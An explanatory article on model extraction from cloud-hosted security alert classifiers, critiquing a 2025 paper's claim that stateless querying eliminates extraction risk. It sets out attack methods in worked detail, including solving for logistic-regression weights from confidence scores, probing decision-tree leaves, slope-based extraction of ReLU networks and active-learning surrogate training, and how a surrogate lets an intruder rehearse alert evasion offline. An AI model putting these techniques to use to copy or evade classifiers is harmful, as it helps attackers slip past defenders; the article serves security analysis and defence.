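# Model extraction from cloud classifiers in security operations, and stateless querying as a defence

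## Cloud classifiers in security operations and what it means to copy one

Model extraction means sending inputs to a machine-learning model and training a second model to reproduce its outputs. This matters to computer security because many organisations now use models on other companies' servers to help decide which signs of attack a person should investigate. A criminal with a good copy could find out in private what the original misses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called AIDR in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*. They wrote that its "stateless" cloud classifier, whose answer depends only on the current query, eliminates this risk. Whether statelessness can do that depends on who sends the queries and what they want the copy for.

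### From sensor to verdict

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and systems that collect an organisation's security alerts, judge them and respond. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Sensors on laptops, servers and networks raise alerts, and a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management) gathers and correlates them. Tier-1 analysts judge the alerts first, tier-2 analysts investigate those that tier 1 passes up, and tier-3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders.

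That first judgement, of how serious an alert is and where it should go next, is called alert triage. In practice, tier 1 either closes the alert or escalates it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, whereas nobody may ever look at a closed alert again, so an attack behind it can continue.

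Almost all alerts are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about one in ten thousand daily alerts were linked to a real attack. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike estimate that reviewing a detection by hand takes an analyst roughly an hour. The SOC they worked with processes nearly a million events in a quarter. At an hour each, reviewing them all would take almost two thousand people working full time.

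SOCs therefore automate, mostly with tools built by others. Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* and found that 79% use some form of AI or machine learning. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product as it comes; only 20% build their own. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that customers who rent a model in the cloud don't need their own hardware or expertise, and usually pay per query. A hosted classifier is a model that runs on someone else's servers, takes an input and returns a category. The input may be an alert, a suspicious file, or an email that an employee has reported as phishing.

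Suppose an accountant opens a spreadsheet, and a macro inside it starts PowerShell, the Windows command tool, to fetch exchange rates. Attackers often run their own commands the same way, so the sensor on the laptop has a rule against it and raises a high-severity alert. The alert's named fields give the command, the program that launched it, the program that launched that one, how common the command is in this company and elsewhere, and the attack technique the rule is meant to catch. The SIEM forwards this record to a hosted classifier. Two seconds later, the classifier returns the label "benign", a score of 0.97, and a one-sentence explanation that the command is common at this company and an ordinary spreadsheet program launched it. The SOC has a rule that closes any alert classified as benign with a score above 0.95, so no analyst opens this one.

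The accountant is invented, but Khanna and colleagues describe a similar real case. PowerPoint had set off an alert for "process injection", a way of hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. Their model labelled the alert benign because a normal Windows process had launched PowerPoint in the normal way. A second model, trained to estimate whether the first is right, gave that label a confidence of 0.99.

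Products differ in how much they return. The minimum is a label-only output, which gives only the category. Many add a confidence score, a number indicating how strongly the model favours that category. Others add reasons. Microsoft documents a Security Alert Triage Agent that marks each alert as a true or false positive, resolves the false positives itself, and attaches a written explanation and a diagram of the steps that led to the verdict.

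### What counts as a copy

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of the problem. An attacker can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot look inside, and tries to learn a second model that closely approximates the first. The model under attack is the target and the attacker's copy is the surrogate. The two can be different kinds of model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, notes that a set of decision trees can serve as a surrogate for a neural network if its answers are close enough to the network's.

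For many neural networks, an identical copy is impossible in principle, however many queries the attacker sends. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why. In a common type of network, anyone can multiply the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive constant and divide the weights coming out by the same constant without changing any output. An attacker therefore can't distinguish the two versions by querying them, and can hope to copy only the network's behaviour.

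A surrogate can be scored on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If *O*(*x*) is the target's answer to input *x*, *Ô*(*x*) is the surrogate's, and *y* is the correct answer, then the surrogate's accuracy is the probability that *Ô*(*x*) = *y*, and its fidelity is the probability that *Ô*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), with *x* drawn from some chosen population of inputs. Ten invented alerts show how much the two scores can differ.

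| | Alert | Correct answer | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Password-dumping tool runs on a server | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 2 | Month-end finance macro starts PowerShell | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 3 | Backup program reads thousands of files | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 4 | Intruder's script starts from a spreadsheet | malicious | **benign** | malicious | **benign** |
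| 5 | Administrator logs in at 3 a.m. | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 6 | Program encrypts a shared folder | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 7 | New updater changes start-up settings | benign | **malicious** | benign | **malicious** |
| 8 | The SOC's own vulnerability scan | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 9 | Stolen password used from abroad | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
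| 10 | Developer runs a home-made tool | benign | benign | benign | **malicious** |

The answers in bold are wrong. The target gets eight of ten right. Surrogate A gets all ten right but matches the target on only eight. Surrogate B is the least accurate, with seven right, but it matches the target on nine because it has copied both of the target's mistakes. An intruder would much prefer B. Row 4 is an attack that the target lets through, and B lets it through too, so an intruder testing scripts on B would find it. A would flag the same script and lead the intruder to give up on an attack that would have worked.

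Real classifiers produce many rows like the fourth and seventh. The system that Khanna and colleagues built was wrong on 17.4% of its test detections.

A fidelity figure can be meaningless if it is measured on the wrong population of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues reported results both for inputs resembling the training data and for inputs drawn evenly from the whole space of possible ones. In a SOC, the choice matters because attacks are rare. If one alert in ten thousand is real, a surrogate that answers "benign" to everything is 99.99% accurate on the daily stream and matches the target on every alert the target also calls benign, but it is worthless to an intruder. Fidelity should instead be measured on the alerts that the intruder's own attack would raise, including all the small variations they might try.

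### Attacks that resemble extraction

Discussions of AI security often group extraction with other attacks, but a defence against one may not stop another. Theft of the weight file is the clearest example. Someone who breaks into the provider's servers and downloads the file gets an exact copy of the model without sending any queries, so limiting what queries return would not prevent the theft.

Other attacks try to recover training data rather than copy the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, and data reconstruction tries to rebuild the records. For a security classifier, those records could be past alerts, including the user names and commands in them. NIST, the US standards institute, listed extraction alongside both under "privacy attacks" in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy. One attack can also help with another: some types of model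 contain training examples, so Tramèr and colleagues recovered significant information about individual data points by extracting the model.

Evasion means getting a malicious input past the classifier. A copy makes evasion easier to prepare, but an attacker can also succeed without one, by luck or by trying one variation after another on the real system. A company that clones a rival's product may have no interest in evasion.

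### Why anyone would want one

One reason to copy a classifier is to save money. A good classifier needs labelled examples, and in security the labels come from people. CrowdStrike's training set held 388,336 detections labelled by analysts. If each took an hour, the labelling would amount to nearly two hundred working years. That overstates the extra work the model required, since a SOC has to review detections anyway, but a newcomer has no such archive. By querying a hosted classifier, the newcomer can collect labels and skip most of the human work. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes the result as a copycat at a fraction of the original cost. A surrogate built for this purpose needs to be accurate, and one that corrected some of the target's mistakes would be a better product.

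The other reason to copy a classifier is to rehearse attacks, and here fidelity matters more. Testing an attack on the real classifier is risky because each failed attempt may leave an alert in somebody's queue. A surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can test ten thousand versions of the spreadsheet script and use only those it classifies as benign. The defender sees nothing until the finished version arrives. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that offline work on a copy also escapes the original's access controls and usage limits. The attacker can also read the surrogate's weights and calculate which small change to an input will flip the answer, which is impossible from outside the target. An input that fools the copy may not fool the target, but Jagielski and colleagues note that it does so more often when the copy's fidelity is higher.

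### Four places an attacker may stand

Extraction needs both questions and answers, and attackers differ a great deal in how many of each they can get.

The first case is the outsider who mailed the accountant a malicious spreadsheet. Their activity reaches the classifier, but they never see the verdict. They also can't write the alert record directly. They can only send emails and files, or run commands on a machine they have already entered, and the sensor turns this activity into fields by rules they may not know. Tramèr and colleagues call such queries "indirect". The outsider may notice that the laptop drops off the network, or that their access still works after a week, but these are poor substitutes for labels. An analyst or another tool may have cut the connection, and after a quiet week the alert may still be waiting in a queue. The outsider therefore has almost nothing on which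 to train a copy by ordinary extraction.

A paying customer is far better placed, because they can install the vendor's sensor on their own machines, run whatever they like, and read everything the product shows its users. If the product also accepts files or records directly, they can control exactly what each query contains. Criminals do seek this position. Lawfare quotes a report by the security company SentinelOne on an underground market in which people buy, sell and rent access to enterprise security tools and their administrative consoles. What the customer learns applies to a victim only to the extent that the victim runs the same model, so the 38% in Crowley's survey who leave vendor tools uncustomised are more exposed in this respect than the 31% who adapt them. Microsoft's agent, for instance, can store corrections from an organisation's analysts and use them to judge reported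 emails, so two customers may get different verdicts on the same message.

Someone with stolen SOC credentials can see the classifier's verdicts on the victim's own alerts. Microsoft requires anyone who views its agent's results to hold at least the agent's permissions, which include managing alerts and, for phishing cases, reading the emails. A thief with such an account can therefore read past alerts alongside their verdicts and reasons, and use them as a training set without making any queries. Getting a verdict on something new is harder because the agent runs when a relevant alert appears, so the thief has to trigger one inside the victim's network, where other people may see it. A stolen key to the classifier's API, if it has one, would remove that obstacle. But the same permissions let the thief close an inconvenient alert, so a copy is worth making mainly because it still works after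 the SOC changes the password.

The cloud provider can query the model it hosts without limit and read every customer's queries and answers, but it has little use for extraction. It already owns any model it built, and a dishonest employee could take the weight file of a model that a customer uploaded. The provider's position does give it the content of the alerts, such as the accountant's user name, if the SOC has not removed it before sending. In AIDR, the design of Zhao and colleagues, the cloud model only sorts alerts into six broad categories, and models on the SOC's premises make the final judgement. The provider never receives those judgements, so it lacks the answers it would need to copy the on-premises models.

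## The proposal to query the cloud classifier statelessly

Zhao and colleagues designed AIDR to avoid a trade-off between speed and explanation. A language model grades alerts more accurately if it first writes out its reasoning, but a long explanation takes several seconds. A verdict alone is faster but gives analysts nothing to check. AIDR therefore writes a few short lines of evidence before its verdict. It makes the final judgement on the SOC's premises because Zhao and colleagues also wanted to keep sensitive logs off other companies' servers.

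### From alert to verdict

Most of the work happens before any live alert arrives. Zhao and colleagues first convert raw logs from many kinds of sensor into one format, which they call normalisation. A general language model then explains each training alert in ten to fifteen steps. The researchers score each step by how strongly the probability of the correct label responds to small changes in it, divided by the step's length in tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write). They keep the three to five highest-scoring steps.

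They then split the alerts into four groups: web intrusion, active exploitation, malicious software, and everything else. Each group has its own expert, a publicly available language model plus extra weights that they train on that group's alerts. These weights are 2–3% of the model's size.

If the alert about the accountant's spreadsheet went to AIDR, the SOC's software would normalise it and send it to a language model in the cloud, called the router. The prompt lists six categories: malware, exploitation, reconnaissance, exfiltration (theft of data), DoS (denial of service, or flooding a system until it fails) and other. The router might return "Malware" and a confidence of 0.7. This reply is about four tokens long and takes about 0.22 seconds.

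Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the six categories map onto the four experts, but an alert labelled "Malware" presumably goes to the expert on malicious software. This expert outputs its lines of evidence, a risk level from low to critical, the type of threat, and its own confidence score. If the router's confidence had been below 0.6, the alert would have gone to a fallback expert trained on a mixture of alerts, or to a human analyst.

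None of the router's six categories is "benign", so an intruder who copied the router could learn which expert will examine their spreadsheet, but not whether that expert will dismiss it. That makes the router a much less attractive target than the classifier that closed the accountant's alert outright.

Zhao and colleagues tested AIDR on part of a collection of 100,000 alerts from mixed sources. It gave the same risk level as human experts on 94.2% of the test alerts and the right threat subtype on 93.7%. A model trained to write long explanations scored 90.1% and 89.6%. AIDR took 2.31 seconds per alert, against 3.89 for the long explanations. They also tried other ways of choosing the expert:

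| How the system chose an expert | Correct risk level | Correct threat subtype |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| By keyword rules | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| Zero-shot cloud router | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| Full AIDR | 94.2% | 93.7% |

"Zero-shot" means that the router works from its prompt alone, with no training on examples of the task. Even with random routing the system graded 87.2% of alerts correctly, so most of its accuracy comes from the experts. Keyword rules came within a point of the zero-shot router on risk level, so someone could write a list of keywords as a rough substitute for that router instead of extracting it.

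### The claim about extraction

Zhao and colleagues make the claim in a single sentence, in a paragraph on privacy and compliance: "Stateless cloud classification eliminates model extraction risks." They don't define "stateless" or say which attacker or model they have in mind. Their experiments cover accuracy, speed, damaged logs and unfamiliar kinds of attack, but not model extraction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that attacks on hosted models usually work through queries alone, so the claim is presumably about the cloud router, the only model the cloud exposes to such attacks.

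The router's prompt reads "Return only: category name and confidence (0–1)", so its output is short but not label-only. A confidence score can tell an attacker more than a category alone. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, gives the usual argument for returning only labels, which is that each response leaks less information useful for making a clone. The language model writes AIDR's score as text, so the score may track the model's internal probabilities only loosely, but it is still more than a label.

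AIDR can't simply drop the score, because the 0.6 threshold decides which alerts go to the fallback. An easy fix, which Zhao and colleagues don't suggest, is for the cloud to apply the threshold itself and return "unsure" as a seventh category.

The router's input is a more serious problem. In the same paragraph, Zhao and colleagues write that IP addresses, accounts and logs stay on the premises, with "only normalized context sent to cloud (4 tokens)". Everywhere else in the paper, the four tokens are the router's output. Its input is the normalised alert, which still includes the IP address, port, process and file hash (a long string of characters that identifies a file's contents). A file hash alone wouldn't fit in four tokens. Unless a further step removes these fields, the cloud receives the IP addresses that are supposed to stay on the premises.

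Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) are more open about the data their system sends to the cloud. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* describes a triage system whose ChatGPT prompts contain the source and destination IP addresses of suspicious traffic. They recommend a local model for sensitive logs and mention anonymising the data first as another option. AIDR could also anonymise its data, but Zhao and colleagues would then have to retest the router's accuracy without those fields.

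### Four meanings of "stateless"

Engineers often call a service stateless if it carries no session context from one request to the next. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes an AI service that works this way. The user's phone sends the whole conversation history with every message, and the server discards its working memory after each reply. Microsoft's Assistants feature does keep context between requests. In *Azure OpenAI Assistants*, a question on a Microsoft help page, a customer pointed out that the feature can continue an old conversation from an ID alone, so Microsoft must be storing the conversation somewhere.

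A stricter meaning is that the answer depends on the current query alone. A service with no session context can fail this test. It might treat every request as a new conversation but refuse to answer an account that has sent a thousand strange queries. If *x*ₜ is the query at step *t* and *y*ₜ is the answer, a stateless classifier *C* computes

*y*ₜ = *C*(*x*ₜ)

whereas a stateful one computes

*y*ₜ = *C*(*x*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁)

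where *S*ₜ₋₁ is whatever the service has recorded from earlier queries. After answering, the stateful service updates its record to *S*ₜ. Language models often choose their words partly at random, which doesn't make them stateful as long as earlier queries have no influence on the choice. A stateless classifier treats the accountant's alert in the same way whether it is the first query of the day or the ten-thousandth, and whoever sent the others.

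The record *S* can take many forms. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used records of past queries to catch evasion attempts, and suggested exploring the same idea against extraction. Pal, Gupta and colleagues built such a detector, VarDetect, in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). It keeps a queue of each user's latest queries, a hundred in their experiments. Once the queue is full, VarDetect measures how far those queries as a group differ from the model's training data, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The defence in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) needs to record only one number per user, a running "privacy cost".

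Even without a separate log, a model can retain a record of customers' queries if the provider trains it further on them, because those queries then affect later answers. The customer who asked about Assistants quoted Microsoft's exception for this case, which is that the models are stateless "unless you explicitly fine-tune" them.

"Stateless" can also mean that the provider keeps no copy of the queries. This is a separate property, because a provider can answer each query independently and still store it. Microsoft calls the language models on its Azure cloud stateless because it stores no prompts or answers in them. But if its abuse monitoring detects a suspicious pattern, Microsoft may store a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for human reviewers. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch this storage off.

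A provider that kept nothing, not even a count of queries, would have no *S* to consult, so its answers could depend only on the current query. Real services usually keep some information. Meta promises not to retain users' messages, but it gives WhatsApp clients anonymous credentials that work only a limited number of times, partly to restrict how often clients can use the service.

Finally, the length of a classifier's answer has nothing to do with what the service stores. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier queries could still return a page of reasoning. A reader of Zhao and colleagues could take "stateless" loosely to mean that the cloud returns a minimal answer, because their claim comes straight after the remark about four tokens. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* lists shortening the output as a defence against extraction. It uses "stateless"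 only for defences that happen to work without a record, and doesn't treat the absence of a record as a defence.

AIDR's router fits the strict definition because Zhao and colleagues write it as a function of only the current alert. The provider could still keep copies, and Zhao and colleagues describe no technical way to prevent that.

### What other stateless services protect

Several large companies have built stateless systems, and their documents show what they expect statelessness to achieve. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The first requirement is "stateless computation on personal user data", which means the servers may use the data only to answer the request, must delete it afterwards, and must not expose it even to Apple's staff. To enforce this, Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging. The servers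 also generate new encryption keys for their storage at every restart, which makes any data left there unreadable. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check it.

*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the promise not to retain users' data can hold if the servers only run a finished model, but that training a model on the data would mean retaining some of it. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extends the system to Google's data centres and keeps the same requirement.

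Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. According to InfoQ (2025), it keeps inputs and results only as long as it needs them to answer the user's query, which Google says stops an attacker from accessing past data. In its technical brief, Google says it aims to make user data available only to the user.

Meta is the most explicit about whom it is defending against. The main asset it protects is users' messages. It lists three kinds of attacker (insiders, suppliers with access to the infrastructure, and users who target other users), but not customers who copy the model. Meta does keep the model private, by withholding the file from the outside researchers who inspect the rest of the system.

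All of these designs are meant to ensure that an intruder on the server finds no old requests. Someone extracting a model doesn't need the server's records, because they sent the queries themselves and can save every answer.

### The argument for the proposal

Zhao and colleagues state their conclusion without arguing for it, but their design offers material for a reasonable argument. With the asset that each premise protects in brackets, it might run as follows:

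1. The router answers each query independently, and the provider keeps no copy. Another customer, or someone who breaks in later, can't recover earlier alerts from it. (SOC data)
2. The SOC removes identifying details before sending an alert. (SOC data)
3. The router returns only a category, so each answer reveals little about how it sorts alerts. (Cloud model)
4. The router is a general-purpose model with a short prompt, so a copy of it would contain little that belongs to the SOC. (Cloud model, by making it less worth stealing)
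5. The experts run on the SOC's premises, and nobody who can reach only the cloud sees their verdicts. (Local experts)
6. Therefore, an attacker who can reach only the cloud can't make a useful copy of the SOC's triage or recover its past alerts.

Keeping the experts on the premises is the best part of this argument, because they do most of the analysis. But this protection doesn't depend on statelessness, and would be just as good if the router logged every query forever. It also does nothing against a thief with a stolen SOC account.

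*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supplies part of the privacy case for keeping no record of queries. Existing extraction detectors examine each user separately, so an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. A single log of everyone's queries would address this, but it would create a new leak. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), many stateful defences compare each new query with all the stored ones and may reject it if it closely resembles any of them. With a shared log, a customer could submit a guess and learn from a rejection that somebody else had already sent something similar. In security work, the guess might be an alert containing the hash of the customer's own malware, and a rejection would suggest that a victim had found it. A router with no log can't leak in this way,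 which protects the SOCs whose alerts would have been logged but doesn't make the router harder to copy.

The premise that the SOC removes identifying details conflicts with the paper's list of retained fields. The premise that the router returns only a category is false with the current prompt, but the "unsure" category would make it true.

How the SOC built the router determines whether a copy would contain anything of the SOC's, and Zhao and colleagues describe the router in two ways. In their introduction and conclusion, they call it zero-shot. In their results, they list the zero-shot router as a separate, weaker variant and credit the full system's 94.2% to "fine-tuned routing", meaning a router trained further on examples.

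If the router is zero-shot, extraction is hardly a concern, because Zhao and colleagues publish the prompt in their paper and anyone with access to the same general model can use it to reproduce the router. They don't name the model, but an attacker could try the few likely candidates.

A fine-tuned router differs because, if the SOC trains it on its own labelled alerts, its answers reflect the work of the SOC's analysts, and a good copy would capture some of that work. The two variants differ by 2.1 percentage points on risk level and 2.5 on threat subtype, which gives a rough idea of how much a copy could gain from the analysts' work, assuming that fine-tuning accounts for the whole difference.

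A SOC could run the fine-tuned router on its premises, next to the experts, and keep those points without exposing the router to outside queries. Zhao and colleagues reject local routing partly because they expect computing power there to be limited. That seems a weak reason, since their design already runs several experts there, each using 16 gigabytes of memory.

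## How repeated queries reconstruct a classifier

If a service returns confidence scores, an attacker can sometimes calculate the classifier's parameters directly with simple algebra. Larger models are too complex for this, so the attacker instead trains a surrogate model on their answers, which usually takes more queries and produces a less accurate copy.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple and very common classifier, usually with two categories. Its input is a list of *d* numbers, called features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and turns the total into a probability:

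*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here *x* stands for the features, *w* for the weights and *b* for the bias. An attacker who sees *p* can reverse the last step:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The attacker chose *x* and can compute the left-hand side, so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and the bias. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries determine all of them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

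Take a toy classifier with two features, weights *w* = (2, −1) and bias *b* = 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three inputs:

| Query | Score | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | *b* = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2.000 and *w*₂ = −0.996. The small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals, and with unrounded scores the attacker would get exactly 2, −1 and 0.5. From labels alone, the attacker would have learned only that the first two inputs fall on one side of the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the label changes) and the third on the other.

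Coarser rounding makes the copy worse, but slowly:

| Decimals in the score | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.000 | −0.996 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 1.953 | −0.979 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 1.792 | −0.811 | 0.405 |

Even the copy from one-decimal scores gives the same label as the target on 99.4% of the square where both features lie between 0 and 1. Rounding loses more information when scores are near 0 or 1. The attacker can work out *w*·*x* + *b* to within 0.02 from a score of 0.50, but a score of 0.97 only places it between 3.32 and 3.66, and a score of 1.00 gives only a lower limit. The attacker can get around this by choosing inputs with mid-range scores, or by sending extra queries and finding the parameters that best fit all the results.

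Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on a range of small datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested. The number of queries depends on how many features the model has, not on how much data it was trained on. Copying a logistic regression trained on ten million alerts therefore takes no more queries than copying one trained on a thousand alerts with the same fields.

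The same idea works for small neural networks, though the equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to search for a solution numerically. One network in these experiments had 2,225 parameters. A copy made with one query per parameter agreed with the network on 98.7% of test inputs, and a copy made with five per parameter agreed on 99.96%. For models with several categories, rounding the scores to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels.

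### Finding the leaves of a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests that lead each input to a leaf, which holds a label and a score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so there is no smooth formula to invert. But the leaves often have different scores, so an attacker can use the score to tell which leaf an input reached. If two inputs are both labelled "malicious", one with a score of 0.837 and the other with 0.912, they must have reached different leaves.

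Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their attack with a toy decision tree that has two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour. The attacker queries a red object of size 50, then tries sizes 0 and 100 and gets a different score each time, so the tree must split on size somewhere on each side of 50. The attacker repeatedly halves each interval and finds that the score changes at 40 and at 60. They then keep the size at 50 and try every other colour, and only red gives the original score. They now know that this leaf contains exactly the red objects with sizes above 40 and up to 60. They explore the other leaves starting from the inputs that landed in them.

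Finding one threshold takes about log₂(*r*/*ε*) queries, where *r* is the feature's range and *ε* is the precision the attacker wants. For a range of 100 and a precision of 0.001, that is 17 queries. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), the number of queries needed to copy the whole tree is at most proportional to *l*²·*d*·log₂(*r*/*ε*), where *l* is the number of leaves, so a tree with twice as many leaves could need four times as many queries.

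The attack is less accurate when leaves share both a label and a score. A tree for detecting email spam had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct combinations of the two, and after 42,324 queries the copy agreed with it on 87.2% of test emails. Tramèr and colleagues then exploited the fact that BigML, the machine-learning service that hosted the tree, accepted inputs with blank fields. When the tree reached a question about a blank field, it stopped and returned the score at that point, so the attacker could read the tree from the top down. This raised agreement to 99.7% and halved the number of queries. Rounding scores is also a better defence here than for logistic regression. Rounding to even three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees that returned categories, because more leaves then shared the same label and score.

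### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also ran their attacks online, against models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. All four copies below matched their targets on every input tested:

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
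| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Copying the income model cost 15 cents at Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction. It was the harder of the two Amazon models to copy, because Amazon sorted each numeric input into a range before passing it to the model and didn't reveal where the ranges began and ended. The attackers found these boundaries by varying one input until the score jumped.

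These results started the modern study of model extraction, although *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the earliest work to 1991. Researchers have since extended exact copying to larger families of models.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, would resist extraction better than single trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed how to copy them perfectly if the service explains each label by returning the most similar input that would have received a different one. If the service answers the query (0.5, 0.5) with (0.5, 0.4), the attacker learns from one query that there is a boundary at 0.4 on the second feature. For single trees, this attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and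 colleagues. A triage tool would reveal a boundary in the same way if it told analysts that an alert would have been labelled benign had the command already run on forty of the company's computers. But the attack also needs the service to search for the nearest differently labelled input within a region the attacker chooses, which few real services would do.

For neural networks, the exact attacks rely on ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As an input moves along a straight line, the network's output follows straight segments and bends wherever one of these units switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that unit's weights. Suppose a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 and the network multiplies its output by 3. When the unit switches on, it adds 6 to the output's slope in *x*₁ and −3 to its slope in *x*₂.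 The attacker measures this change, (6, −3), which is the weight vector (2, −1) up to a scale factor, and repeats the process for each unit, layer by layer.

With this approach, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) produced some copies whose outputs differed from the target's by less than a ten-trillionth on all but about a billionth of inputs. Returning scores for only the few most likely categories would not do much to protect a classifier. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found that, for networks using PReLU, a variant of ReLU, the number of scores returned had no significant effect on the effort extraction took. Liu and colleagues went on to attack image-recognition networks without knowing their layout in advance, and recovered the layout of every network they tested.

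These attacks need very precise outputs because the attacker measures a slope by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and a tiny rounding error in either can swamp the result. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) improved the estimates by combining all of the network's outputs. The gains were clearest at 32-bit precision, but many deployed models use 16 bits. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the fast exact attacks still typically depend on 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks. A language model like AIDR's router is far outside that range. It also writes its confidence as text, so the attacker has no formula to reverse.

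### Training a surrogate

For a model like that, an attacker can fall back on a general method:

1. Choose some inputs.
2. Send them to the target and save the answers.
3. Train a surrogate to give the same answers.
4. Look for new inputs on which the surrogate is least certain.
5. Send those to the target, add the answers to the training set, and retrain. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 4 saves queries. If the surrogate gives one input a 0.99 chance of being malicious and another a 0.51 chance, the target's answer to the first probably won't improve the surrogate. The second is close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so the target's answer will show which way to move the boundary.

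Machine-learning researchers had studied this procedure for years as active learning, in which the learner reduces human labelling by picking the examples a person should label. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an extraction attack is the same problem, except that the target classifier supplies the labels instead of a person. They define an attack as a method that uses at most *q* queries to produce a copy with an error of at most *ε*, with a probability of at least *γ*. Any active-learning method that can invent its own examples and meets those limits is therefore also an extraction attack, so attackers can use methods directly from the active-learning literature.

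An attacker who chooses which inputs to query can need far fewer of them than one who relies on random examples. Suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the target labels everything below some threshold benign and everything above it malicious. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand random examples, but only about ten queries if the attacker always queries the middle of the remaining interval. For a margin of error *ε*, the number needed falls from roughly 1/*ε* to log(1/*ε*).

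Most classifiers have more complicated boundaries, and the gain varies. For one family of curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random candidates, sent only the one closest to the surrogate's boundary, retrained, and repeated. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' earlier version of the loop. On neural networks, however, Tramèr and colleagues had found little benefit in choosing uncertain inputs over random ones.

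*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is closer to security work, because its targets classify tabular data with named fields, much like alert records. The attack starts with one example of each category and creates varied new ones by mixing and altering them. It then takes pairs of inputs with different labels and searches between them, halving the gap eight times, so that many of its queries land near a boundary. Finally, it moves single fields just past the quartiles of the attacker's own data. One target sorted crops into 17 types using seven measurements. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack reached 91.6% fidelity on a logistic regression and 91.3% on a random forest. A simpler attack that changed random fields by a fixed step reached 38.9% and 64.3% with the same budget.

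The method is not reliable, though. Fidelity was only 49.6% on a decision tree that recognised handwritten digits. Magara and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's probabilities and let them train the same type of model as the target, but a real attacker would have to guess the model type.

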